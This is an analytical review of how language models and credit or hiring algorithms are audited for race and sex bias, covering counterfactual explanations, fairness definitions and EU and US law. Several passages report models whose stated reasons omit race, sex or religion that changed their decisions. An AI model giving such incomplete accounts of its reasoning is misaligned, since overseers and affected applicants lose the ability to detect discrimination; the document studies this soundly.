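In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five language models sort 9,346 descriptions of emergency patients into five levels of urgency. Swapping the patient's sex and first name changed the level in 9.9 percent of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and in 43.8 percent for Nemotron-3-Super. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of these changes could be due to chance. For Gemini-3-Flash, repeating the same prompt changed the level only 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 11.7 percent for the swapped pairs.

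A model's output can change often when the patient's sex is changed without either sex faring worse overall. Nemotron's changes went in both directions almost equally, while DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent level to the female version about twice as often as to the male version. When Young and Matthews changed the word for the patient's sex but kept the name, DeepSeek still favoured men, but Gemini's smaller bias towards men disappeared, so an audit that changed only that word would not have detected it.

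Changing many cues at once creates the opposite risk, because some of them may carry information an employer could legitimately use. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Five models, most of them several years old, estimated salaries 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions.

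The researchers then paired male names with the female descriptions, and female names with the male descriptions, on 300 résumés. The male descriptions raised the salary in every case. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four when the prompt described a senior expert with fairness training. Where the name and pronouns had a measurable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the rest came from wording that either a man or a woman could have used.

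The medical study by Deb Purkayastha and colleagues has a similar weakness. They put phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of exam questions, and 20 percent of answers changed. But when a question didn't open with an age, the program inserted 45, even for a case about a newborn, so age probably caused some of the changes.

Several recent studies of hiring decisions find that models favour women, whereas the salary estimates favoured men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models reading Japanese résumés gave women higher scores, and traces the effect mainly to the name. A model may thus favour women when it chooses whom to interview and men when it suggests pay, so a test of one decision doesn't show whether the other is biased, or in which direction.

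### Whether the stated reasons mention race or sex

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, but an auditor can't rely on that reasoning to mention race or sex when either influenced the answer. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models often justify stereotype-based answers without mentioning the stereotyped feature.

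Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether language models' hiring decisions depend on race and sex. They changed the names on résumés and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the models treated the versions almost equally. When the prompt also described a real company, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of black and female candidates.

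The researchers searched the stated reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o read them, and found no mention of race or sex. They then checked the reasons given for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had changed with the candidate's race or sex, and again found no mention of either. Chance could explain a few of the 63 changes, but not an interview rate that was 10 to 11 points higher for black and female candidates.

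In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such omissions. One language model proposes cues that might matter, such as sex, religion or a formal tone, and for each cue writes pairs of applications that differ in it. The model under test then decides on both applications in each pair. Random changes in its decision should favor each version equally often, so a clear imbalance shows that the cue matters. The method reports a cue as hidden if the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the cases in which its decision changed.

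The researchers ran this on seven models, using decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Hidden cues to sex and race shifted acceptance rates by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, always in favour of women and minorities. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, giving a high ratio of debt to income as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

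Language models do sometimes mention race and sex. The method sets aside any cue that a model cites more often, so its list of hidden cues contains only omissions. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one racial cue in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6 percent. Grok sometimes counted diversity in a student's favour, and in loan decisions it noted people's backgrounds and called them irrelevant. The method counts such a denial as a mention, even though it may be false. The pairs may also differ in more than the intended cue, since a language model writes them. A quality check removed 42 percent of the proposed cues for this reason, and it probably missed some.

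Karvonen and Marks also found a way to test for race inside the model, where it does have something like a column of its own. They recorded the network's internal values, called activations, for texts about black and white people, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction $u$ that represents race. While the model reads a résumé, they move each set of activations $v$ to the midpoint $b$ along that direction:

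$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)\,u$$

If a gap in interview rates disappears after the edit to the model's activations, the model's internal representation of race was helping to cause the gap. The researchers tested this on résumés without names that mentioned either a historically black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured the résumés that mentioned historically black universities, which could have reflected the universities' prestige. But the edit removed most of the gap, although the researchers had derived the edit from texts that didn't involve these universities. Because the method requires access to the model's activations, an outside auditor can use it only on models whose weights are available.

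## How explanations come to leave race out

A language model's stated reasons can leave out race without anyone having planned it, but in tools that explain decisions based on tabular data, the omission is often deliberate and well meant. Developers of recourse tools hold race fixed because a rejected applicant can't change it. This improves the advice, but it also rules out the explanation that would have shown an auditor that the model uses race.

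### Frozen features

Take the lender that accepts white applicants who score at least 5 and black applicants who score at least 8. If its explanations hold race fixed, the lender tells every rejected black applicant to reach a score of 8. A lender that required 8 from everyone would send these applicants the same explanations, so black applicants couldn't tell the two lenders apart even if they all compared their explanations.

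If the lender uses a single score, an auditor with letters from both groups could easily spot the difference, because the figure in white applicants' letters would be 5. If the lender uses fifty features, one applicant's letter may be about income and another's about debt, so the auditor would have to find applicants of different races who matched on nearly everything else.

Freezing also removes evidence about proxies. In the Catalan data on young offenders, the model that Goethals and colleagues trained predicted that 28 foreigners would reoffend, and for seven of them the prediction would have changed if they had been locals. A young offender can't change foreign status or its proxy, national group, so a recourse tool would freeze both. The seven would have received advice about some other feature, or no explanation if no other change was enough to alter the prediction.

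For this reason, Goethals and colleagues drop both plausibility and actionability, the requirement that a person could make the suggested changes. An explanation that changes someone's sex isn't actionable, but it reveals direct dependence on sex. They also cite later work by Wachter, who argues that decisions based on characteristics people can't change are likely to rest on stereotypes, and that the law should protect people from such decisions. On that view, an auditor should start with the features that a recourse tool holds fixed.

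Explanations meant as advice must meet both requirements. An applicant can't act on being told that she would have got the loan at nineteen with thirty years of employment. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that even changes to ordinary features can make poor advice. In their example, an applicant could get credit by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he would do better to wait. If he needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job, income may be the more useful feature to mention. But a new job also resets his length of employment, so he could raise his income as advised and still not meet the lender's requirements.

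To give good advice, a lender has to know a lot about the applicant's life, including facts about health or family that it should not collect. An auditor checking how a model treats race doesn't need this information, because that treatment doesn't depend on what applicants can change.

Holding race fixed in an explanation can also harm the applicant it is meant to help. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations built around the easiest changes might conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and might lead people to believe that it depended on factors under their control. An applicant misled in this way would try to raise her income when she could have contested the decision.

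### The choice among true explanations

Explanations can leave race out even when nobody holds it fixed. A decision usually has many valid explanations, the company chooses which one to send, and it can nearly always find one that doesn't mention race. If the model accepts anyone of the applicant's race, copying that person's other features into the applicant's record gives a valid counterfactual with the same race. This is impossible only if the model rejects everyone of that race, which the law-school network came close to doing with black students.

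A company can end up with such an explanation without bad intentions. Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders with different training data, which leads the first to treat a year in a job as equal to $5,000 of income and the second to treat it as equal to $10,000. An applicant could get a loan from either by earning $8,000 more or by staying in her job for another year. The first lender will tell her to stay, which it counts as the smaller change, and the second will tell her to earn more. Both statements are true, and she has no way of knowing that another explanation existed.

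The choice also lets a company serve its own interests. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender explaining a refusal must choose an interest rate for the imagined loan, and could pick the most profitable one. A company that fears a discrimination claim has an equally clear reason to choose an explanation that doesn't mention race. A developer can even train a model that makes unfair decisions but produces explanations that look fair.

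Asher and colleagues explain how a true explanation can mislead. A counterfactual statement depends on unstated conditions. "If I had dropped this glass, it would have broken" is true only because the floor is hard and gravity is as strong as usual. In their example of the bank that would have lent to a man on €50,000, the statement "If your income had been €100,000, you would have got the loan" also depends on an unstated condition, that the applicant is still a woman. Her sex, the protected attribute, determined the €100,000 figure but is not mentioned in the explanation.

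Asher and colleagues also consider what the listener will conclude. People ask for an explanation when a decision surprises them, and they learn from it which of their beliefs was wrong. This applicant was wrong to assume that the bank treated men and women alike, since €50,000 was enough for a man. She will instead conclude that she was wrong to think €50,000 was enough. Asher and colleagues therefore want an explanation to resolve the listener's surprise and expose any bias against her, and choosing the explanation with the smallest distance guarantees neither.

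### What the law requires companies to disclose

The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation when a company makes a fully automated decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a phone company turned a customer down because of a credit agency's assessment, yet the same agency sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The agency also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her personal data it used.

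By that standard, an explanation that leaves out race isn't sufficient if race was one of the model's inputs. The court held that people need to understand the reasons for a decision so that they can contest it. An applicant who doesn't know that a company used her race can't object to that. She may have good grounds to object, because Article 22 allows automated decisions based on sensitive data, including racial or ethnic origin, only under narrow conditions such as explicit consent. Sex isn't on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, but the company must still disclose that it used it. An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed sex, date of birth and address among the kinds of data that the agency should disclose.

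A company could argue under the judgment that "With 5,000 more income you would have been accepted" is a sufficient explanation, since the court accepted that describing the effect of changing a person's data may be enough. This argument is easiest to reconcile with the duty to say which data the company used if the company also lists the data. Even so, if a model receives a postcode and not race, the company can comply by disclosing that it used the person's address. The judgment does not require it to add that the postcode stands in for race.

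A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An authority may therefore learn that a model uses race or sex even if the applicant isn't told. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that an Austrian rule that normally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. However, Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that the European Parliament was still considering a draft regulation that would amend the GDPR.

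The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person had the final say. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including ones used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The decision must also seriously affect someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

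If race decided the outcome, it would almost certainly be a main element of the decision. A company could more easily defend leaving race out of its explanation if race had shifted the score slightly without changing the result. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the GDPR's definition of the right to explanation also applies to the AI Act. If so, a company would have to disclose that the system used race even if the effect was small.

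In practice, people can't use this right yet. Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, along with most of the AI Act. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The text adopted by the Council of the European Union (2026) sets the new date at 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that Article 86 covers. No system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, according to a Council document on the original proposal.

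Under the amended Act, the rules cover a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that starts using its model in 2027 and does not significantly change its design might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

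American law began requiring lenders to give reasons much earlier, through adverse-action notices. According to Barocas and colleagues in 2019, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, required a lender that refused credit to state its specific, actual reasons and to include every principal one. But neither clearly defined a principal reason, and a notice could be as vague as "length of residence", without saying whether the applicant had lived at her address for too short or too long a time.

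The official commentary on Regulation B suggested two ways for a lender to find the principal reasons. The lender could identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of applicants who had only just passed or of all applicants. Neither method involves finding the smallest change that would have reversed the decision.

Suppose a scorecard gives white applicants 10 points for race and black applicants none, and 90 percent of those who only just pass are white. Their average for race is 9 points, so a black applicant falls 9 points short. If she falls 5 points short of their average on income and less on everything else, race is the first reason for her refusal. A counterfactual search that held race fixed might have returned higher income as the only change she needed. The comparison group matters here too. If half of all applicants are black, her shortfall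 on race is only 5 points under the second method, which compares her with all applicants. Barocas and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether lenders use either method.

A notice that left out race would have broken these rules if race was a principal reason. But in practice lenders gave no more than four reasons, so race could go unmentioned if it came fifth. Lenders also had a strong incentive not to name race, because the statute that requires the notice also prohibits discrimination in lending, and they would have been admitting to discrimination in writing. A notice that didn't mention race was therefore not good evidence that the lender had ignored it.

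### Safeguards

Barocas and colleagues say companies should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and they want the law to require this. Disclosure is more useful if a company commits to a method before it sees the results. For the lender with two thresholds, putting slightly more weight on changes to race removed race from every rejected applicant's explanation. A company that could choose afterwards could pick that weight and disclose it truthfully. The commitment should cover the distance function and its weights, the list of frozen features, and the rule for choosing between equally near points. If the search starts from random points, the company should fix those too, because otherwise it could rerun the search until race disappeared from the explanations.

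Barocas and colleagues also suggest a fiduciary duty, like the one that requires a lawyer to act in a client's best interests. A lender under such a duty couldn't choose an explanation based on what was profitable or safe for itself. It would presumably also have to tell an applicant that race had counted against her, since she would want to know.

A lender can keep advice to applicants separate from auditing. It can hold race fixed in the explanations it sends to applicants and let an auditor run the same search with race allowed to change, then compare the distances as CERTIFAI does. Equal distances wouldn't prove that the lender ignores race, so the auditor should also run the flip test.

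If race isn't an input, the auditor has to compare groups, as PreCoF does, and for that someone needs a record of each applicant's race. In the EU, a new Article 4a of the amended AI Act makes this easier by letting companies use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They have to protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias, if not sooner. But as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out, the article allows but doesn't require companies to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk. It also forbids them to share the sensitive data with anyone else, so an outside auditor couldn't obtain records of race under it. A data protection authority is better placed to get them, because the GDPR lets it demand all the personal data and other information it needs for its work.

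Returning several explanations makes selection harder, but ten explanations can all leave out race if the company chooses them freely. A better rule would require the nearest valid point with the applicant's race unchanged and the nearest one for each other race. A black applicant with a score of 2 would then learn that she needed a score of 8 as a black applicant and 5 as a white one. If the lender instead ignored race and accepted everyone with a score of 5, both figures would be 5, showing that changing her race made no difference to the score she needed.

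However, each further explanation reveals more of the model. The bank that looks only at income and debt could tell its applicant that she needs either 5,000 more income or 2,500 less debt. Those two counterfactual points lie on the bank's decision boundary, which is a straight line, so anyone who knows this can draw the line through them and work out the whole rule. Working out a neural network would take more explanations, but Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist providing them for this reason, and because applicants could use them to game the model. A company could instead give the full set of explanations to a data protection authority, whose staff have a legal duty to keep it confidential, and send the applicant only the nearest point for each race.

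## Whether a changed race variable shows discrimination

Suppose a lender sends a rejected black applicant an explanation that includes race, and the undo test confirms that the model depends on the race entry. The sentence "You would have got the loan if you were white" could mean that the model would have accepted her record with only the race entry changed. It could also mean that she would have got the loan if she had lived as a white person, perhaps with a different school, job and address. A counterfactual search tests only the first claim. Either claim can be true when the other is false, and even both together may not be enough for a court to find discrimination.

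### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues base their definition of fairness on the claim about a person's life. They start from a causal model, a set of equations for how each fact about a person arises from other facts and from background traits that nobody has recorded. Write $A$ for race, $X$ for the recorded features, $U$ for the background traits and $\hat Y$ for the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if the following equation holds for every person and every other race $a'$, where the subscript on $\hat Y$ is the race set in the causal model:

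$$P(\hat Y_{a}=y\mid x,a)=P(\hat Y_{a'}=y\mid x,a)$$

The left side is the probability of a prediction $y$ at the person's actual race $a$, and the right side is the probability of the same prediction had her race been $a'$. Both sides use what her actual record reveals about $U$. Computing the right side takes three steps:

1. Infer the person's background traits from her record.
2. Change her race in the causal model.
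3. Recompute everything that race influences, such as her test scores, and then the prediction.

A flip test also changes race, but it leaves every other entry in the record as it was.

### Two models with opposite results

Suppose an employer sets applicants a test, and being black ($A=1$) lowers a person's score by 5 points because of worse-funded schools:

$$X=U-5A$$

Here $U$ is the score the applicant would have got without this disadvantage. The employer hires anyone whose model output is at least 62. A score-only model outputs the test score and does not take race as an input. A corrected model adds 5 points to the score of any applicant recorded as black.

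A black applicant scores 60. By the equation, her $U$ is 65, so she would have scored 65 if she had been white.

| | Score-only model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Output for her actual record | 60 (rejected) | 65 (hired) |
| Output if only the race entry changes | 60 (rejected) | 60 (rejected) |
| Output if she had been white | 65 (hired) | 65 (hired) |
| Direct dependence on race? | No | Yes |
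| Counterfactually fair? | No | Yes |

The corrected model also rejects a white applicant who scores 60. A search could correctly report that the model would have accepted his record with the race entry changed to black, and the undo test would confirm this. But he would still have been rejected if he had been black all his life, because he would have scored 55 and the model would have added 5, bringing him to 60.

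The results differ because a flip test holds the test score fixed, and the same score corresponds to a different $U$ in each group. An applicant who scores 60 has a $U$ of 65 if black and 60 if white. Kusner and colleagues make this point with an equation of the same form.

They also describe a car insurer that charges more for red cars. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that considers only the car's colour will overcharge people of that race. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression that uses both colour and race corrects for this and is counterfactually fair. Deleting race from the inputs would introduce the unfairness, much as deleting sex widened the gap between boys and girls in the student data.

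For the law-school data, Kusner and colleagues assumed that race and sex influence every recorded score, so they couldn't use any score unadjusted. In one version, they predicted each student's LSAT score and grade average from race and sex, then used only the differences between the actual and predicted values for the grade prediction. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables. Changing a student's race entry changes those differences, so a flip test on the whole procedure would normally show direct dependence on race, even though the procedure is counterfactually fair under their assumptions.

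All of this depends on the causal model being right. If being black lowers the test score by 3 points rather than 5, our applicant would have scored 63 as a white person. The corrected model gives her 65, so it would no longer be counterfactually fair, and the error would be in her favour. Nobody can observe the score she would have got as a white person. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that experiments generally can't test such assumptions, even when researchers can intervene on every variable, and they advise treating the models as provisional. The flip test doesn't use a causal model, so its result would be the same whether the true figure was 3 or 5.

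Some explanation methods are meant to describe what would happen in the world. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, object that ordinary counterfactual explanations ignore how one feature affects another. Their system, LEWIS, uses a diagram of which attributes influence which. It calculates, among other things, the probability that a rejected person would have been accepted if an attribute had been different and the attributes it influences had changed accordingly.

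Suppose the score-only model rejects black applicants whose scores are spread evenly from 42 to 62. Those with at least 57, a quarter of the group, would have been hired if they had been white, so race gets a score of 25 percent even though the model never receives it. Under the corrected model, race gets a score of zero. These figures describe how race affects people's chances, not how the race entry affects the model.

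### The objection that race can't change alone

Several philosophers and legal scholars think it is a mistake to imagine changing a person's race while keeping other things fixed. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the argument in steps before rejecting it. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if someone treats her worse than others and her race causes this.
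2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is possible to intervene on race separately from the other variables.
3. Race is a social construct, so it is impossible to intervene on it separately.
4. Causal models therefore can't represent racial discrimination.

American courts and researchers on algorithmic fairness use the causal definition of discrimination. It also underlies experiments in which researchers send employers matched résumés with different names. In the best-known one, Mossé and colleagues report, résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with black-sounding names.

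The requirement of separate intervention, known as modularity, comes from causal modeling. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain it with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A causal diagram has an arrow from sex to choice of department, and arrows from both to admission. To isolate the direct effect of sex, a researcher imagines changing sex while everyone applies to the same department. This change makes sense only if each arrow is a mechanism that could change without altering the others.

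Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories don't work like this, using Catholicism as an example. Attending Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is, not an effect of being Catholic the way a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. If all Catholics went to a Saturday service at a temple instead, the religion itself would have changed, but a causal diagram would show the same religion with a different effect. In their view, the expectation that men do mathematics is likewise part of what sex means in our society.

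Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes this argument about race. A researcher who wants two candidates to differ only in race might give both a high-school diploma. But segregation has left many black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may read the same diploma differently depending on the candidate's race. The candidates then differ in more than race, even though they match on paper. If the researcher removed every such difference in meaning, only physical signs such as skin colour would be left. Discrimination would then be only a dislike of certain physical features, like a dislike of freckles, and it would be hard to explain why it needs its own laws.

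Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, also apply the objection to counterfactual explanations. In their example, Nora is told that she would have got a mortgage if she had not been Latina. They examine which of the main theories of race gives this sentence a clear meaning. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race consists of social relations, nobody can change it for one person while leaving the rest of society unchanged. The remaining theory is that race is a biological trait, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

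They add that it is unclear which possible world counts as nearest. A Nora who isn't Latina might live at the same address, or at the address she would probably have had if she weren't Latina. Someone has to choose between these worlds, just as someone has to choose a distance between two races when searching for the nearest counterfactual.

To test for counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues change a person's race and recompute everything that race influences. Kasirzadeh and Smart wrongly describe this as keeping the person's other features the same. Correcting the mistake doesn't answer their objection, because someone still has to work out what race influences and what is part of race.

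### Replies to the objection

The simplest reply is that an audit changes only the model's input. The race entry in a record is a number or a word, and anyone with access to the input can change it without changing the other entries, whatever is true of race in society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept a similar point about human decisions. They write that it is easy to tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but doesn't attend Mass, and to observe what happens. They deny only that the result isolates the effect of Catholicism.

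This reply seems right but narrow. Whether the model returns different outputs for these two records doesn't depend on which theory of race is correct. But an auditor can't tell from this comparison whether the difference is wrong.

A related reply, made about human decisions, is that discrimination depends on how the decision-maker perceives race. Mossé and colleagues attribute this reply to Greiner and Rubin. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) report that most researchers on causal inference now define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equate it with illegal disparate treatment. Kusner and colleagues likewise say that an experiment that changes the names on job applications intervenes on "race perception". Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people don't agree on what the perception of race is either. The dispute matters little for a model with a race column, but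 the auditor of a model that takes résumés as input has to decide which names, schools and clubs signal race.

Other researchers divide race into parts. According to Mossé and colleagues, Sen and Wasow propose that race is a bundle of attributes and that discrimination occurs if any of them causes worse treatment. Weinberger's version refers to the signals of race.

Mossé and colleagues treat race as a cause, but at a higher level than the attributes that make it up. They compare race to colour, using the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. An object cannot change from red to blue without changing its exact shade, say from crimson to cyan, but its colour still causes the pecking. Similarly, changing a person's race means changing some of the attributes that make it up. They argue that it is a mistake to put race and these attributes side by side in one causal model.

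This works only if different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect, as different changes from red to blue would for the bird. Some AI models don't meet this condition for sex. In the emergency-triage experiment, one language model's small bias towards men disappeared when the researchers changed the word for the patient's sex but kept the name. An auditor of that model should report the effect of each cue separately, because sex has no single effect.

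The approach also requires a list of what makes up race, and people disagree about what belongs on it. On some accounts the list includes housing conditions, so a lender that decides by postcode might be acting on part of what race is, rather than only on a proxy for it. Mossé and colleagues don't settle such questions, but they say their framework makes each side's assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them.

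A more practical response is to compare real people. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, point out that changing an applicant's race but not their zip code may produce a profile that hardly anyone in the population has. They instead match each applicant with a real person from the other group who has similar finances and the same repayment outcome. They don't claim that the match shows what would have happened to the applicant had they belonged to that group. The match also can't prove direct dependence, because the two people may differ in zip code and much else. The method also requires someone to decide which features count as financial. Popoola and Sheppard include income and credit score but leave out addresses and some occupations.

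Researchers who study path-specific effects make a similar decision on the causal diagram. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), they trace the effects of race along each path and allow only the effects on paths they consider fair. If the employer's critics consider the path from race through schooling to the test score unfair, the score-only model fails. If they consider it fair, the score-only model passes and the corrected model fails, because its 5 extra points are a direct effect of race on the output.

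### Uses of the method that the objection affects

The objection does not weaken the flip test or the undo test as tests of a model's inputs. It is much more damaging to counterfactual fairness, which requires an exact account of how race changes a person's record. It also affects explanations that applicants will read as claims about their lives. A lender could avoid that reading by writing "The model would have accepted this application with the race entry changed to white."

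Showing discrimination takes more than showing dependence, and Kohler-Hausmann's argument for this is hard to dismiss. She considers matched-résumé experiments valuable evidence, but she thinks people accept the results as discrimination because they already agree that candidates with those qualifications deserve the same treatment. She imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical résumés and in identical skirts. If employers reject the man more often, changing the applicant's sex has changed the outcome, but whether this is discrimination depends on what one thinks employers can fairly expect people to wear at work.

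Most people would agree that a lender should give the same answer to applicants with the same income and debts, so if changing only an applicant's race changes the model's decision, that is strong evidence of discrimination. It is less clear what the same result shows in medicine. Kasirzadeh and Smart mention, without endorsing the practice, that researchers on prostate cancer screening treat race as an acceptable factor.

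### Direct discrimination

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. The legal test for it can look much like a flip test. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, which Phenomenal World (2019) quotes, the court considered whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had stayed the same. In a 2020 sex discrimination case, which Mossé and colleagues quote, the Supreme Court described the test for but-for causation, in which courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

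If an employer used the earlier lender's two thresholds, 5 for white applicants and 8 for black applicants, race would be a but-for cause of rejection for a black applicant who scored 6. Race would not be a but-for cause for a black applicant who scored 2, even if her explanation included it. Her explanation would still be useful evidence for black applicants who scored between 5 and 8.

Title VII, the main American statute on employment discrimination, also has a broader test. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann quote its text, which requires only that race was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the decision. The applicant with a score of 2 could argue that race was a factor in the standard the employer applied to her. The employer would reply that she failed both standards.

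Popoola and Sheppard go further and write that a lender commits disparate treatment if it approves a man for his credit score and a woman for her employment history, even if it approves men and women equally often. The woman would struggle to show this with the but-for test if she would also have been approved as a man.

Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that showing the influence of a protected attribute doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination, because there may be factors that justify using the attribute. In a legal case, a race-changing explanation that passes the undo test therefore establishes only that the race entry can affect the output. The claimant may still have to show that it affected her own result, that the company acted on the model's output, and that no exception applies.

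Exceptions matter for the corrected model because it uses race to undo a disadvantage, yet a white applicant with a score of 60 could prove with a single flip test that the employer would have hired a black applicant with the same score. The plaintiffs' expert made a similar claim in the lawsuit over admissions at Harvard, estimating that an Asian-American man with a 25 percent chance of admission would have had a 36 percent chance if the university had treated him as white, and a 95 percent chance if it had treated him as African-American. Kohler-Hausmann argued that such figures, even if correct, don't settle whether the university did anything wrong. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023. An employer that adopted the corrected model could not use counterfactual fairness as a defence, because the legal test changes the applicant's race but not the test score.

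### Indirect discrimination

A rule can be unlawful without using race. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in American law, occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. In European law, a rule is justified if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In American law, the usual defence is that the rule serves a genuine business need.

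The score-only model is the kind of rule these laws address. It treats every applicant with a 60 the same, but black applicants score 5 points lower for reasons unrelated to their ability. A claimant would start by comparing how often the employer hires each group. The employer could then try to show that the test predicts job performance.

No explanation of this model can include race, but the claimant doesn't need one that does. A comparison between groups, such as PreCoF, is more helpful because it identifies the rule that the company has to justify. A law school could probably justify using the LSAT, but a lender might struggle to justify using postcodes.

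Counterfactual fairness is stricter than these laws because it allows no business justification. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a borrower who defaults because a prejudiced employer wouldn't hire him. Race then affects who defaults, so even a perfect prediction of default would not be counterfactually fair. A lender accused of disparate impact could cite the accuracy of that prediction in its defence.

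An employer that knows about the 5-point gap therefore risks a lawsuit whether it keeps the score-only model or switches to the corrected one. Black applicants may sue over the first model's impact, and white applicants may sue over their treatment under the second. The employer could look for another test with a smaller gap, which would avoid using race in individual decisions.

### American rules in 2026

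The US federal government has largely withdrawn from regulating disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has changed Regulation B, which covers credit discrimination, reversing a longstanding ban on lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Federal Trade Commission, like other federal agencies, has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

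On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB in federal court over the new rules. Rouzer's account comes from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second lawsuit against the rollback. The change to Regulation B applies only to credit. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an agency can't remove it by changing a regulation.

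The government has also made it harder for lenders to use race to help disadvantaged applicants. Special purpose credit programs let lenders offer credit on terms designed for groups that have had trouble getting it. According to Rouzer, the revised Regulation B prohibits some types of these programs. Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that in August seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance encouraging such programs. A lender that added points to black applicants' scores, as the corrected model does, would take a considerable legal risk.

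For credit decisions, these changes make direct dependence on race matter more in law than differences between groups. If the new Regulation B survives in court, a lender whose model never receives race and relies on postcodes will face less risk of action by federal regulators, however many black applicants it rejects. An applicant could still argue that the lender chose postcodes to exclude black people, which would be deliberate discrimination. Comparing explanations could show that postcodes had this effect, but she would need other evidence, such as the lender's internal messages, to show that the lender intended it.
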